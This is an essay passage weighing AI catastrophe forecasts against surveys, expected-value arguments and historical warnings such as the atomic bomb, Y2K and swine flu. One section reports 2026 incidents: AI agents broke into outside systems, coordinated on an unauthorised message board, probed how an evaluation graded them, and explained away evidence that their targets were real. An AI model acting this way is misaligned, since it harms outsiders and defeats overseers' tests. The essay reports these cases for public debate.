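The largest body of opinion comes from a survey that Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has led several times since 2016. In 2023 her team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

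Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply to the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it hard to attribute the figure to activists, but it also means that many of the respondents had hardly thought about the subject.

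People who choose to attend events about AI risk give far higher estimates. Before a public discussion at Harvard, the median listener put the probability between 40% and 60%. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who work on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100.

Among the most recent figures are those in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey of AI experts, the general public and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in May and June 2026. The question was whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave different answers for two scenarios:

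| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates include disasters from which humanity would recover and leave out a loss of control in which few people die, so they don't quite measure AI risk in the strict sense.

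Discussion has done little to bring the estimates together. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament hoped that debate and prizes would lead experts and superforecasters to converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that they didn't. The median expert ended with a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of the same size by 2100, and the median superforecaster with about 2%. In a 2023 follow-up, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent two months examining why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%.

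Individuals differ even more. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates as high as 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that many people give no time frame and mean different things by "doom". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, gives 10–20%. But in an interview quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he also said that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

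### Multiplying the harm by its probability

One reply to Gainsburg accepts that the catastrophe is uncertain and works out the expected harm, here counted in deaths:

expected deaths = number of people × probability that they all die

For 8 billion people, a probability of 0.1% gives 8 million expected deaths, 1% gives 80 million, and 10% gives 800 million. Even at the sceptics' 0.1%, the expected deaths roughly equal the number of people tobacco kills in a year.

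The value of acting is a different quantity:

expected lives saved = number of people × reduction in the probability

Lowering the probability by 0.01 of a percentage point, say from 5% to 4.99%, saves 800,000 lives in expectation, more than malaria kills in a year. A sceptic about "likely enough" can therefore have a better reason to act than a pessimist who doubts "preventable by acting now". If the sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks a treaty would halve it, then by their estimate the treaty would save 4 million lives in expectation. This reasoning gives the pessimist no reason to act, even if they put the risk at 10%, if they think nothing can change it.

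The calculation's main weakness is that there is no agreed way to set the probability. Suppose a reader trusts the worried group and the sceptical group equally. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.1% is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which gives the low figure more weight, is about 1.4%. The expected toll is 800 million by the first method and about 113 million by the second, and statisticians have arguments for both. It is even harder to estimate how much a particular law or pause would reduce the probability, because that can't be inferred from an opinion about the size of the danger.

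AI Impacts defends the use of rough numbers by arguing that any decision to rush or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. The survey also showed that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to a common belief. Grace concludes, rightly it seems, that the figures are a better reason to study the question urgently than to act on their exact values.

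The calculation can also let tiny chances of vast harms dominate every choice. If extinction would prevent the lives of 10^23 future people, reducing its probability by one in ten billion is worth 10^13 lives, over a thousand times the Earth's present population. By that standard, almost any project with a remote chance of preventing extinction beats almost any project that saves people now. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a person could escape responsibility for a large risk by dividing it into many small ones.

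A probability of 1% or 10% is far above such a cut-off, so the expert estimates do not by themselves lead to fanaticism. Fanaticism is more of a problem for individuals, because one campaigner or donor may change the probability by less than one in a billion. A change of one in a billion is worth eight expected lives if we count only people alive today, which is a sensible reason to spend a career on something, but a hundred trillion if we count 10^23 future people.

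Acting wrongly can also do harm, and the same arithmetic applies to that harm. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the population. Some opponents of a pause argue that advanced AI could cure much of what kills them, so a delay would lead to more deaths. On the extreme assumption that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of extra research would remove a tenth of the risk should still favour the delay if they put the risk at 10%, but not if they put it at 1%.

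Supporters of a pause reply that declining to hurry a cure isn't the same as killing the patient, and that this calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later. Including future generations makes the case for delay overwhelming, but only by relying again on the enormous numbers that lead to fanaticism. A pause might also increase the danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead, in which case it would be expected to lose more lives than it saved.

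### Risk as a wrong in itself

Another reply to Gainsburg is that putting people at risk can wrong them even if it never harms them. This reply doesn't depend on adding up expected deaths. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the shooter has still wronged the stranger. The researcher Jacob Coxon made this kind of accusation when resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Franzen reports.

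If imposing a grave risk on people without their consent is wrong, then the companies are already wronging everyone they put at risk. It then matters little that the catastrophe lies in the future or that nobody can see it. This reply also supports the step in Elmore's argument that treats running the risk as a wrong at least comparable to slavery in gravity.

An obvious objection is that everyone imposes risks on everyone else. A person who drives to the shops slightly raises a pedestrian's chance of dying, and a right against all such risks would forbid ordinary life. The usual answer is that driving is regulated through rules, licences and compulsory insurance, and that it benefits nearly everyone, including most pedestrians. AI companies can say that their products also benefit nearly everyone, but they can't yet point to comparable binding rules. The possible harm from AI is also far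 greater than from a car trip, because it includes the death of everyone on Earth.

People can wrong others by putting them at risk, even if the risk alone does no harm. Some philosophers deny that risk is itself a harm, because the sleeping stranger is no worse off when the chamber turns out to be empty. The Model Penal Code, on which many US states have based their criminal law, nonetheless makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death, even if nobody is harmed.

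A more serious difficulty is that the revolver has a known chance of firing, while the chance of an AI catastrophe is unknown. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, told journalists that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If he is right, an AI developer may be more like someone waving a toy gun. According to Axios, Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and the upper end of that range exceeds the one-in-six chance that the revolver fires. The accusation of reckless endangerment therefore fits Amodei much better than LeCun, although both build AI. Even in Amodei's case, the accusation depends on a forecast, though the forecast is his own.

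Even if the companies are wronging everyone, the wrong may not be comparable to slavery. Enslaved people lost their freedom with certainty and often for life, whereas most people in 2026 live as they would have anyway. Comparing the two requires weighing a chance of losing everything against the certainty of bondage, and the revolver example doesn't show how to do that.

### Values and forecasts

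Gainsburg said that reasonable people can disagree about AI. Many respectable people disagreed about slavery too, but mainly about whose interests the law should count. Americans in 1858 knew that slaveholders bought, sold and whipped human beings, so more information about plantations could not have settled the dispute. A year earlier the Supreme Court had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens, and Chief Justice Roger Taney had argued that the country's founders saw them as having "no rights which the white man was bound to respect".

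The debate over slavery was partly about facts and predictions. Planters claimed that enslaved people lived better than English labourers, and that abolition would ruin the colonies. But a person could believe both claims and still think slavery was wrong.

Almost everyone in the argument about AI agrees that human extinction would be terrible. Franzen, a journalist who is not worried about it, thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. Someone can share his values and still disagree with him about what will happen. Values matter more when people weigh future generations against those who might die waiting for a cure.

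This limits what the comparison with slavery can show. Someone who understood slavery and felt no need to oppose it had failed morally, but someone who does nothing about AI because they expect it to go well may still care about other people, whether or not they are right about the facts. Gainsburg's objection therefore weakens the comparison more when it is used to persuade the public than when it is used as Elmore originally used it, against people who already share the frightening forecast.

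Forecasts can be self-serving. Predictions of ruin suited the planters, and predictions of safety suit companies that sell AI. A warning can also suit the person who gives it, as David Sacks implied when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Such a motive is a reason to check a forecast but does not refute it. Evidence can narrow a dispute about forecasts, unlike the dispute over Taney's ruling, but the two months that worried and sceptical participants spent together show how slow this can be.

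### What the incidents of 2026 made tangible

Gainsburg wrote in December 2025, before AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their systems entered other people's computers. In the largest, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

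Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models got into real systems during security exercises. The instructions for each exercise said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw similar behaviour from one of the same models after deliberately leaving internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs.

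These events weaken the objection that nobody can see the danger. They show that AI agents will sometimes harm outsiders to complete a task, without being asked to, and that developers may not foresee this. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). The company at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's point that the company had also blamed the misconfiguration in a letter to Congress, then retreated from that letter.

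The incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Anthropic found that its models never pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The models also lacked the safeguards that the company puts on released models. In a simulated version of one incident, the model responsible was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Readers could find the decline reassuring or the remaining 30% alarming. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community mostly expects the problem to grow as agents learn to reason covertly, and look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. Arguing from these break-ins that humans will lose control still requires a forecast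 about stronger systems.

Politicians and the public took notice. On 30 September, METR's president described the incidents at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In a September poll that Franzen cites, 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and a Bloomberg journalist saw a year's worth of change in one week. Critics have accused the pollster of asking leading questions. The poll also came a day after Coxon's resignation, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to tangible incidents and how much to another warning.

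The remaining danger has proved difficult to measure. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that "there are no settled methods" for telling whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control, and a model that does well on a safety test may only have learned to pass the test. In August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk from misalignment in the company's own models at "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. One limitation it listed was that the models might be better at acting covertly than the company believed.

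In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning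 threshold for AI that automates research.

The October review shows a tangible gap in the evidence, but not a tangible catastrophe. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, that protection will weaken as companies build stronger ones, and a low rating for July 2026 is weak evidence about later models. In that case, people who want to wait for tangible harm are relying on a smaller disaster to come first. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed think that fairly likely. Their median probability was 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, with even odds that it would come by 2035 if it came at all. Some forecasters expected such warnings to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

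## Earlier warnings that proved right and earlier warnings that proved wrong

Past forecasts of harm are a closer match for AI risk than slavery and factory farming, which were already doing harm when campaigners took them up. As with AI risk, people had to decide whether to believe the forecasts. Early warnings about the atomic bomb and Covid came true. The famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 did not happen, and people still dispute whether the Y2K computer bug was a false alarm.

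### Szilárd, Fermi and the 10% chance

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron hitting an atom could release two more neutrons, each of those could hit another atom, and the energy would multiply. Szilárd had recently fled the Nazis and had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs, so he saw the military use at once. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The historian Spencer Weart writes that for more than five years Szilárd was the only person concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy.

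Szilárd almost gave up just before the discovery that proved him right. None of the elements he tested sustained a chain reaction, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Szilárd heard the news in January, cancelled his letter, and began asking other physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions.

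Leo Szilárd asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell his colleague Enrico Fermi that fission might lead to bombs. As Szilárd later told the story, Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilárd and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying from pneumonia.

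Szilárd thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilárd it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

The exchange bears on what counts as "likely enough", and Rabi's reasoning would have been sound even if the chain reaction had turned out to be impossible. But Szilárd was only asking physicists to delay publishing a few papers. A 10% chance of an atomic bomb easily justified that, but it might not have justified closing every physics laboratory in America. Rabi's remark is a good answer to someone who would do nothing about a 10% risk from AI, but it doesn't settle how much to give up to reduce that risk.

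The physicists could also improve on Fermi's estimate quickly. Szilárd borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw in one afternoon that fission releases neutrons. Nobody has found a comparable experiment for AI risk, which is one reason worried and sceptical forecasters still disagreed by a factor of 200 after two months together.

### What Szilárd's warnings achieved

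As part of his campaign for secrecy, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris in February 1939, but Joliot-Curie refused to hold back his results. According to OSTI, a US government office that publishes a history of the bomb, the physicists' attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed. The second French paper appeared on 22 April. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that it had the effect on German scientists that Szilárd had feared. A week after the paper appeared, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

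Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, studied these efforts in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. She wanted to check the story that Szilárd had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that several of his forecasts were right, including that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. His patent did not keep the idea secret or bring it to the military's attention. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and could probably have been expected to slow the German project, but they may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

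*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) supports this mixed verdict. Once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week, so secrecy could have caused only a short delay. Szilárd had more success keeping research on graphite secret. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes a reactor possible, and he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that it was suitable. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too.

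In August 1939 Szilárd drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but the American programme spent only about $15 million in its first three years, less than a hundredth of what it spent in the next three. Grace concluded that the committee did not appear to have caused the later acceleration. Ord largely credits the acceleration to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew over from Britain to ask why the Americans had ignored a British report on the bomb. Oliphant found that the committee's chairman had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists.

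The Einstein–Szilárd letter is an awkward precedent for people who want to slow AI down, because Szilárd was asking for faster research. He feared a German bomb, as many people in AI companies now fear a less careful rival. The Germans never came close, and after the war Einstein said that if he had known they would fail, he "would have done nothing". Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what the scientists knew. He adds that signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme, and that Soviet spies passed on the scientists' results, which greatly sped up the Soviet one.

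Szilárd had helped start the American atomic bomb programme, but in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan an informed chance to surrender. The petition never reached Truman, and the head of the project dismissed many of the signatories. Ord concludes that the atomic scientists had "significant foresight about the major issues" and some notable successes, but were "not obviously creating good effects overall".

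So the bomb is good evidence that experts can see a technology coming years ahead, but weaker evidence that acting early can prevent the danger. Ord also warns against expecting AI to follow the same course, since governments built the bomb as a weapon during a world war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) traces how scholars apply nuclear history to AI in 43 works, including both studies.

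### The warning that the air might burn

The Manhattan Project also produced a false alarm about human extinction. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create unprecedented heat on Earth, which might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that the reaction was impossible, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

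Ord admires the scientists for checking, but not the conditions in which they did it. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the work, and the people doing the calculations had strong reasons to want a bomb. American bomb scientists later made a serious mistake in a calculation they had spent much longer on. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force.

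Both sides can cite this episode. It shows that a brilliant scientist's frightening argument can be wrong, and that it was right to investigate the argument before the test. AI companies that judge the safety of their own models have the same conflict of interest as Teller's colleagues. Outside reviewers such as METR reduce that conflict, but they can't do a calculation that rules out the danger.

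### Covid as a warning and as a panic

In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI tools, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone who stockpiled toilet paper seemed odd. Within about three weeks the whole world had changed. Shumer believed AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid.

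He argued mostly from his own work. He could describe an app to an AI system, leave his computer for four hours, and come back to find that the system had written the code, clicked through the buttons and corrected the faults it found. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience within one to five years. He advised paying for the best models, practising with them for an hour a day, and building up savings.

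The essay is therefore more about jobs than AI risk in the strict sense, and it advises readers to adapt to AI, not to prevent anything. On its own terms, it supports the claim that change is coming soon. Even for that claim, the comparison leaves out what made the early Covid warnings so good. By February 2020 epidemiologists could count the cases, estimate how many people each patient infected, and see what had happened to the hospitals in Wuhan. Shumer had to assume that other professions would follow programming, even though a legal argument can't be tested by running it, as a program can. He had some evidence for this, including a managing partner at a large law firm who spent hours a day using AI and compared it to a team of junior lawyers.

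There is also little reason to believe a warning just because it seems overblown. SARS caused alarm in 2003 and killed fewer than 800 people. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that, without further action, Ebola could infect as many as 1.4 million people in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January. The whole West African epidemic reached about 28,600 recorded cases. Health workers helped limit the number of cases, but someone who remembers only Covid in February 2020 will overestimate how often a distant outbreak becomes a global disaster.

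*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), published in September and subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", uses the same pandemic to warn against alarm. Michael Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, are adequate for any threat from AI, and notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, a former competition regulator, had separately reached similar conclusions. He thinks there is no single thing called AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security.

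Shumer and Lind both appeal to Covid, but Shumer means the weeks when most people ignored an accurate warning, whereas Lind's title refers to the panic. A person can believe both that the early warnings about the danger of the virus were accurate and that some governments kept schools closed for too long. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which supports the early warnings. But evidence that the virus was dangerous was not evidence about which measures would work.

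Hurried action sometimes helped during the pandemic. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and had very few Covid deaths before most of its adults were vaccinated. Delaying the spread of the virus was valuable because it gave scientists time to develop vaccines. For a pause in AI development to help in the same way, researchers would need to use the time to develop something comparable, such as a reliable way to control more capable systems.

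Lind's proposal is also easier to accept for ordinary harms than for extinction. The laws he has in mind mostly punish companies after something has gone wrong. The threat of punishment can deter a firm from selling a defective product, but nobody would be left to enforce the laws after human extinction.

### The famines that did not come

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, killed a few million people worldwide, and the global death rate fell.

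In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich predicted that population growth would cause mass famine, but he paid too little attention to rising harvests. Plant breeders had developed new kinds of wheat and rice that gave far more grain when farmers used fertiliser and irrigation. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before the book came out, and its wheat harvest nearly doubled between 1965 and 1971. Ehrlich's defenders can't easily say that his warning prevented the famine, because the breeding had begun in the 1940s and he had said that no emergency programme could prevent it.

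AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) calls Ehrlich's predictions highly dubious but sees some similarity between his case and AI risk. He was warning of a severe and new threat, had little help from other scientists, and did not expect to learn along the way whether his remedies were working. The similarity in scientific support has since weakened, because more than 100 experts now contribute to an international report on AI safety. To avoid repeating Ehrlich's mistake, a forecaster who extrapolates AI capabilities should also ask how fast the methods for controlling AI are improving.

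The alarm about population contributed to harm. Ehrlich supported compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. In 1976–77, while Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was ruling by emergency powers, India sterilised about eight million people in a year, many under heavy pressure. India's population programme was older than Ehrlich's book, so he didn't cause this, but fear of famine made such measures easier to defend. This history is a reason to doubt that drastic action on AI would do little harm if the warnings turned out to be wrong.

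Ehrlich did not accept that he had been wrong. In 2009 he and Anne Ehrlich, who had helped write the book, said that perhaps its most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future. He could say this because he still expected a collapse at some later, unspecified date. Some forecasts of AI catastrophe also have no date, which makes them just as hard to refute.

### Whether Y2K was a false alarm

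Programmers in the early decades of computing often stored a year as two digits to save memory. A computer might then read the year 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate pensions, interest payments or delivery dates. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion beforehand to find and fix the problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Engineers who worked on the Y2K repairs tend to think their work was the reason little went wrong. They had found real errors by setting test systems' clocks forward, and a few errors they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

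Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that if the Y2K repairs had prevented a disaster, the places that did much less should have suffered much more. Italy, Russia and many small businesses started late or did little, yet they also had few serious problems. This is a good argument because it compares those who took the precaution with those who didn't. The engineers answer that some of these countries relied less on computers and benefited from the corrected software that large suppliers shipped to everyone. They could also concentrate on the repairs that others had already found to be important.

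It is reasonable to conclude that the Y2K bug was real and that banks and power companies needed to fix it, but that the threat was partly exaggerated, since a good deal of the money went on systems that could have been fixed after they failed.

If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, people will have the same dispute, probably with worse evidence. There may be no equivalent of Italy, since one company's uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger even countries that had been careful. Y2K was also a much easier problem. Everyone knew the date and the cause, anyone could test a repair in advance, and AI Impacts judged it easy to solve even with a fairly late start. The Y2K effort is evidence that people can co-operate on a technical danger with a deadline, but not that they can when experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

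### Counting false alarms

Famous cases such as Y2K can't show how common false alarms are. The European Environment Agency tried to find out. Its first collection of historical warnings, in 2001, covered only dangers that officials had ignored for too long. The editors invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless precaution, but found none suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the editors thought Y2K might be worth examining later.

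Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm about health or the environment for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second collection in 2013. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. For each case they consulted reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, and then individual studies if there was nothing better.

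"The precautionary principle and false alarms — lessons learned" (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reviewed 88 cases that had been described as false alarms. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's category | What it means | Cases | Example |
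|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | The evidence shows that the danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Never regulated | People raised an alarm but no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Critics overlooked other dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
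| False alarm | A government acted against a risk that did not exist | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The sample came from people who were looking for false alarms, so it should contain unusually many. It contained only four, which counts against the claim that acid rain and the ozone layer were scares that came to nothing.

But the number depends heavily on the definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, yet it does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. That definition makes sense in a study of regulation, but less so for estimating how often alarming claims are true. The 11 unregulated cases should not all be counted as false either, since one is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

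The 32 undecided cases matter more, because scientists rarely prove that something is safe and a false alarm can therefore remain "undecided" for decades. At the time, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in people. The evidence on mobile phones has become more reassuring since 2013, and a large review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link with brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner regarded another 32 cases as settled, 28 as real risks and four as false alarms. If every undecided alarm eventually proved false, the danger would be real in fewer than half of the 64 cases.

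Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They favour more precaution and conclude that fear of false alarms should not prevent it where it is warranted. Opponents see the precautionary principle, in the words of Cambridge Network, as "a blunt instrument with which to bludgeon new technologies to death". The dispute provides little evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe, because nearly all the cases concern chemicals, foods, medicines and pollution, which scientists could test on animals or measure in people.

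One of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Experts reasoned from history that it would return the next winter, since new strains had always led to major epidemics and these seemed to come every eleven years. President Ford said he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

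About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, with six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what the experts knew and how many people might have died.

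One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. The AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 asked for something like this stockpile when they requested tools that could slow AI if necessary. Their proposal would do less harm than an immediate pause if the alarm is false. But like the stored vaccine, it only works if a clear sign arrives early enough for people to act.

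### Technologies that became ordinary

Besides false alarms, some opponents of urgent action cite technologies that changed the world without ending it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through society over decades, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and better computer security.

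Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why earlier technologies spread slowly. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came around forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to need similar changes before they can rely on AI, and they expect the most caution where mistakes are most dangerous. Their analogy links cause to outcome, which Thomas Reid's did not when he inferred life on other planets. If that link holds for AI, it is a serious argument against the claim that the danger will come soon.

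The electricity analogy works better for AI's benefits than for some of its dangers. A hospital has to change its routines before AI can improve its care, but an AI system that can find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computers can harm them without any change on their part. Hugging Face, for example, didn't have to adopt anything before OpenAI's agents attacked it. AI systems can also make plans of their own, unlike electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that better security would have limited the damage, and that the same defences help against human criminals. Whether such defences would be enough against superintelligence depends on how capable it becomes, which we can't learn from the history of electricity.

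Some technologies became ordinary partly because people took early warnings about them seriously. Electricity caused fires and killed workers in its first decades, and American insurers and engineers agreed on a national safety code in 1897. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. At a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, they agreed to resume under strict rules, which regulators relaxed as the experiments proved safe. The disaster never came, but the scientists lost little by being careful. Someone could cite this episode as a false alarm or as a model of how to pause.

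In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made an argument from past technology scares. People who argue this way can cite many silly examples. In the 1890s some doctors warned that cycling would give women a permanently strained expression called "bicycle face", and in 1954 US senators held hearings on whether comic books turned children into criminals. These examples are good reasons to give little weight to fear alone. They are weaker evidence about AI because, unlike some AI developers, few bicycle makers or comic publishers thought their own products might kill everyone.

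Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, argues more broadly that societies usually overregulate new technologies. If he is right, warnings about AI need no extra emphasis and may already be leading governments to regulate too much. Nuclear power is probably the best example for his side. Even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, it has killed hundreds of times fewer people than coal per unit of electricity, yet public fear and expensive rules helped stop many countries from building more of it.

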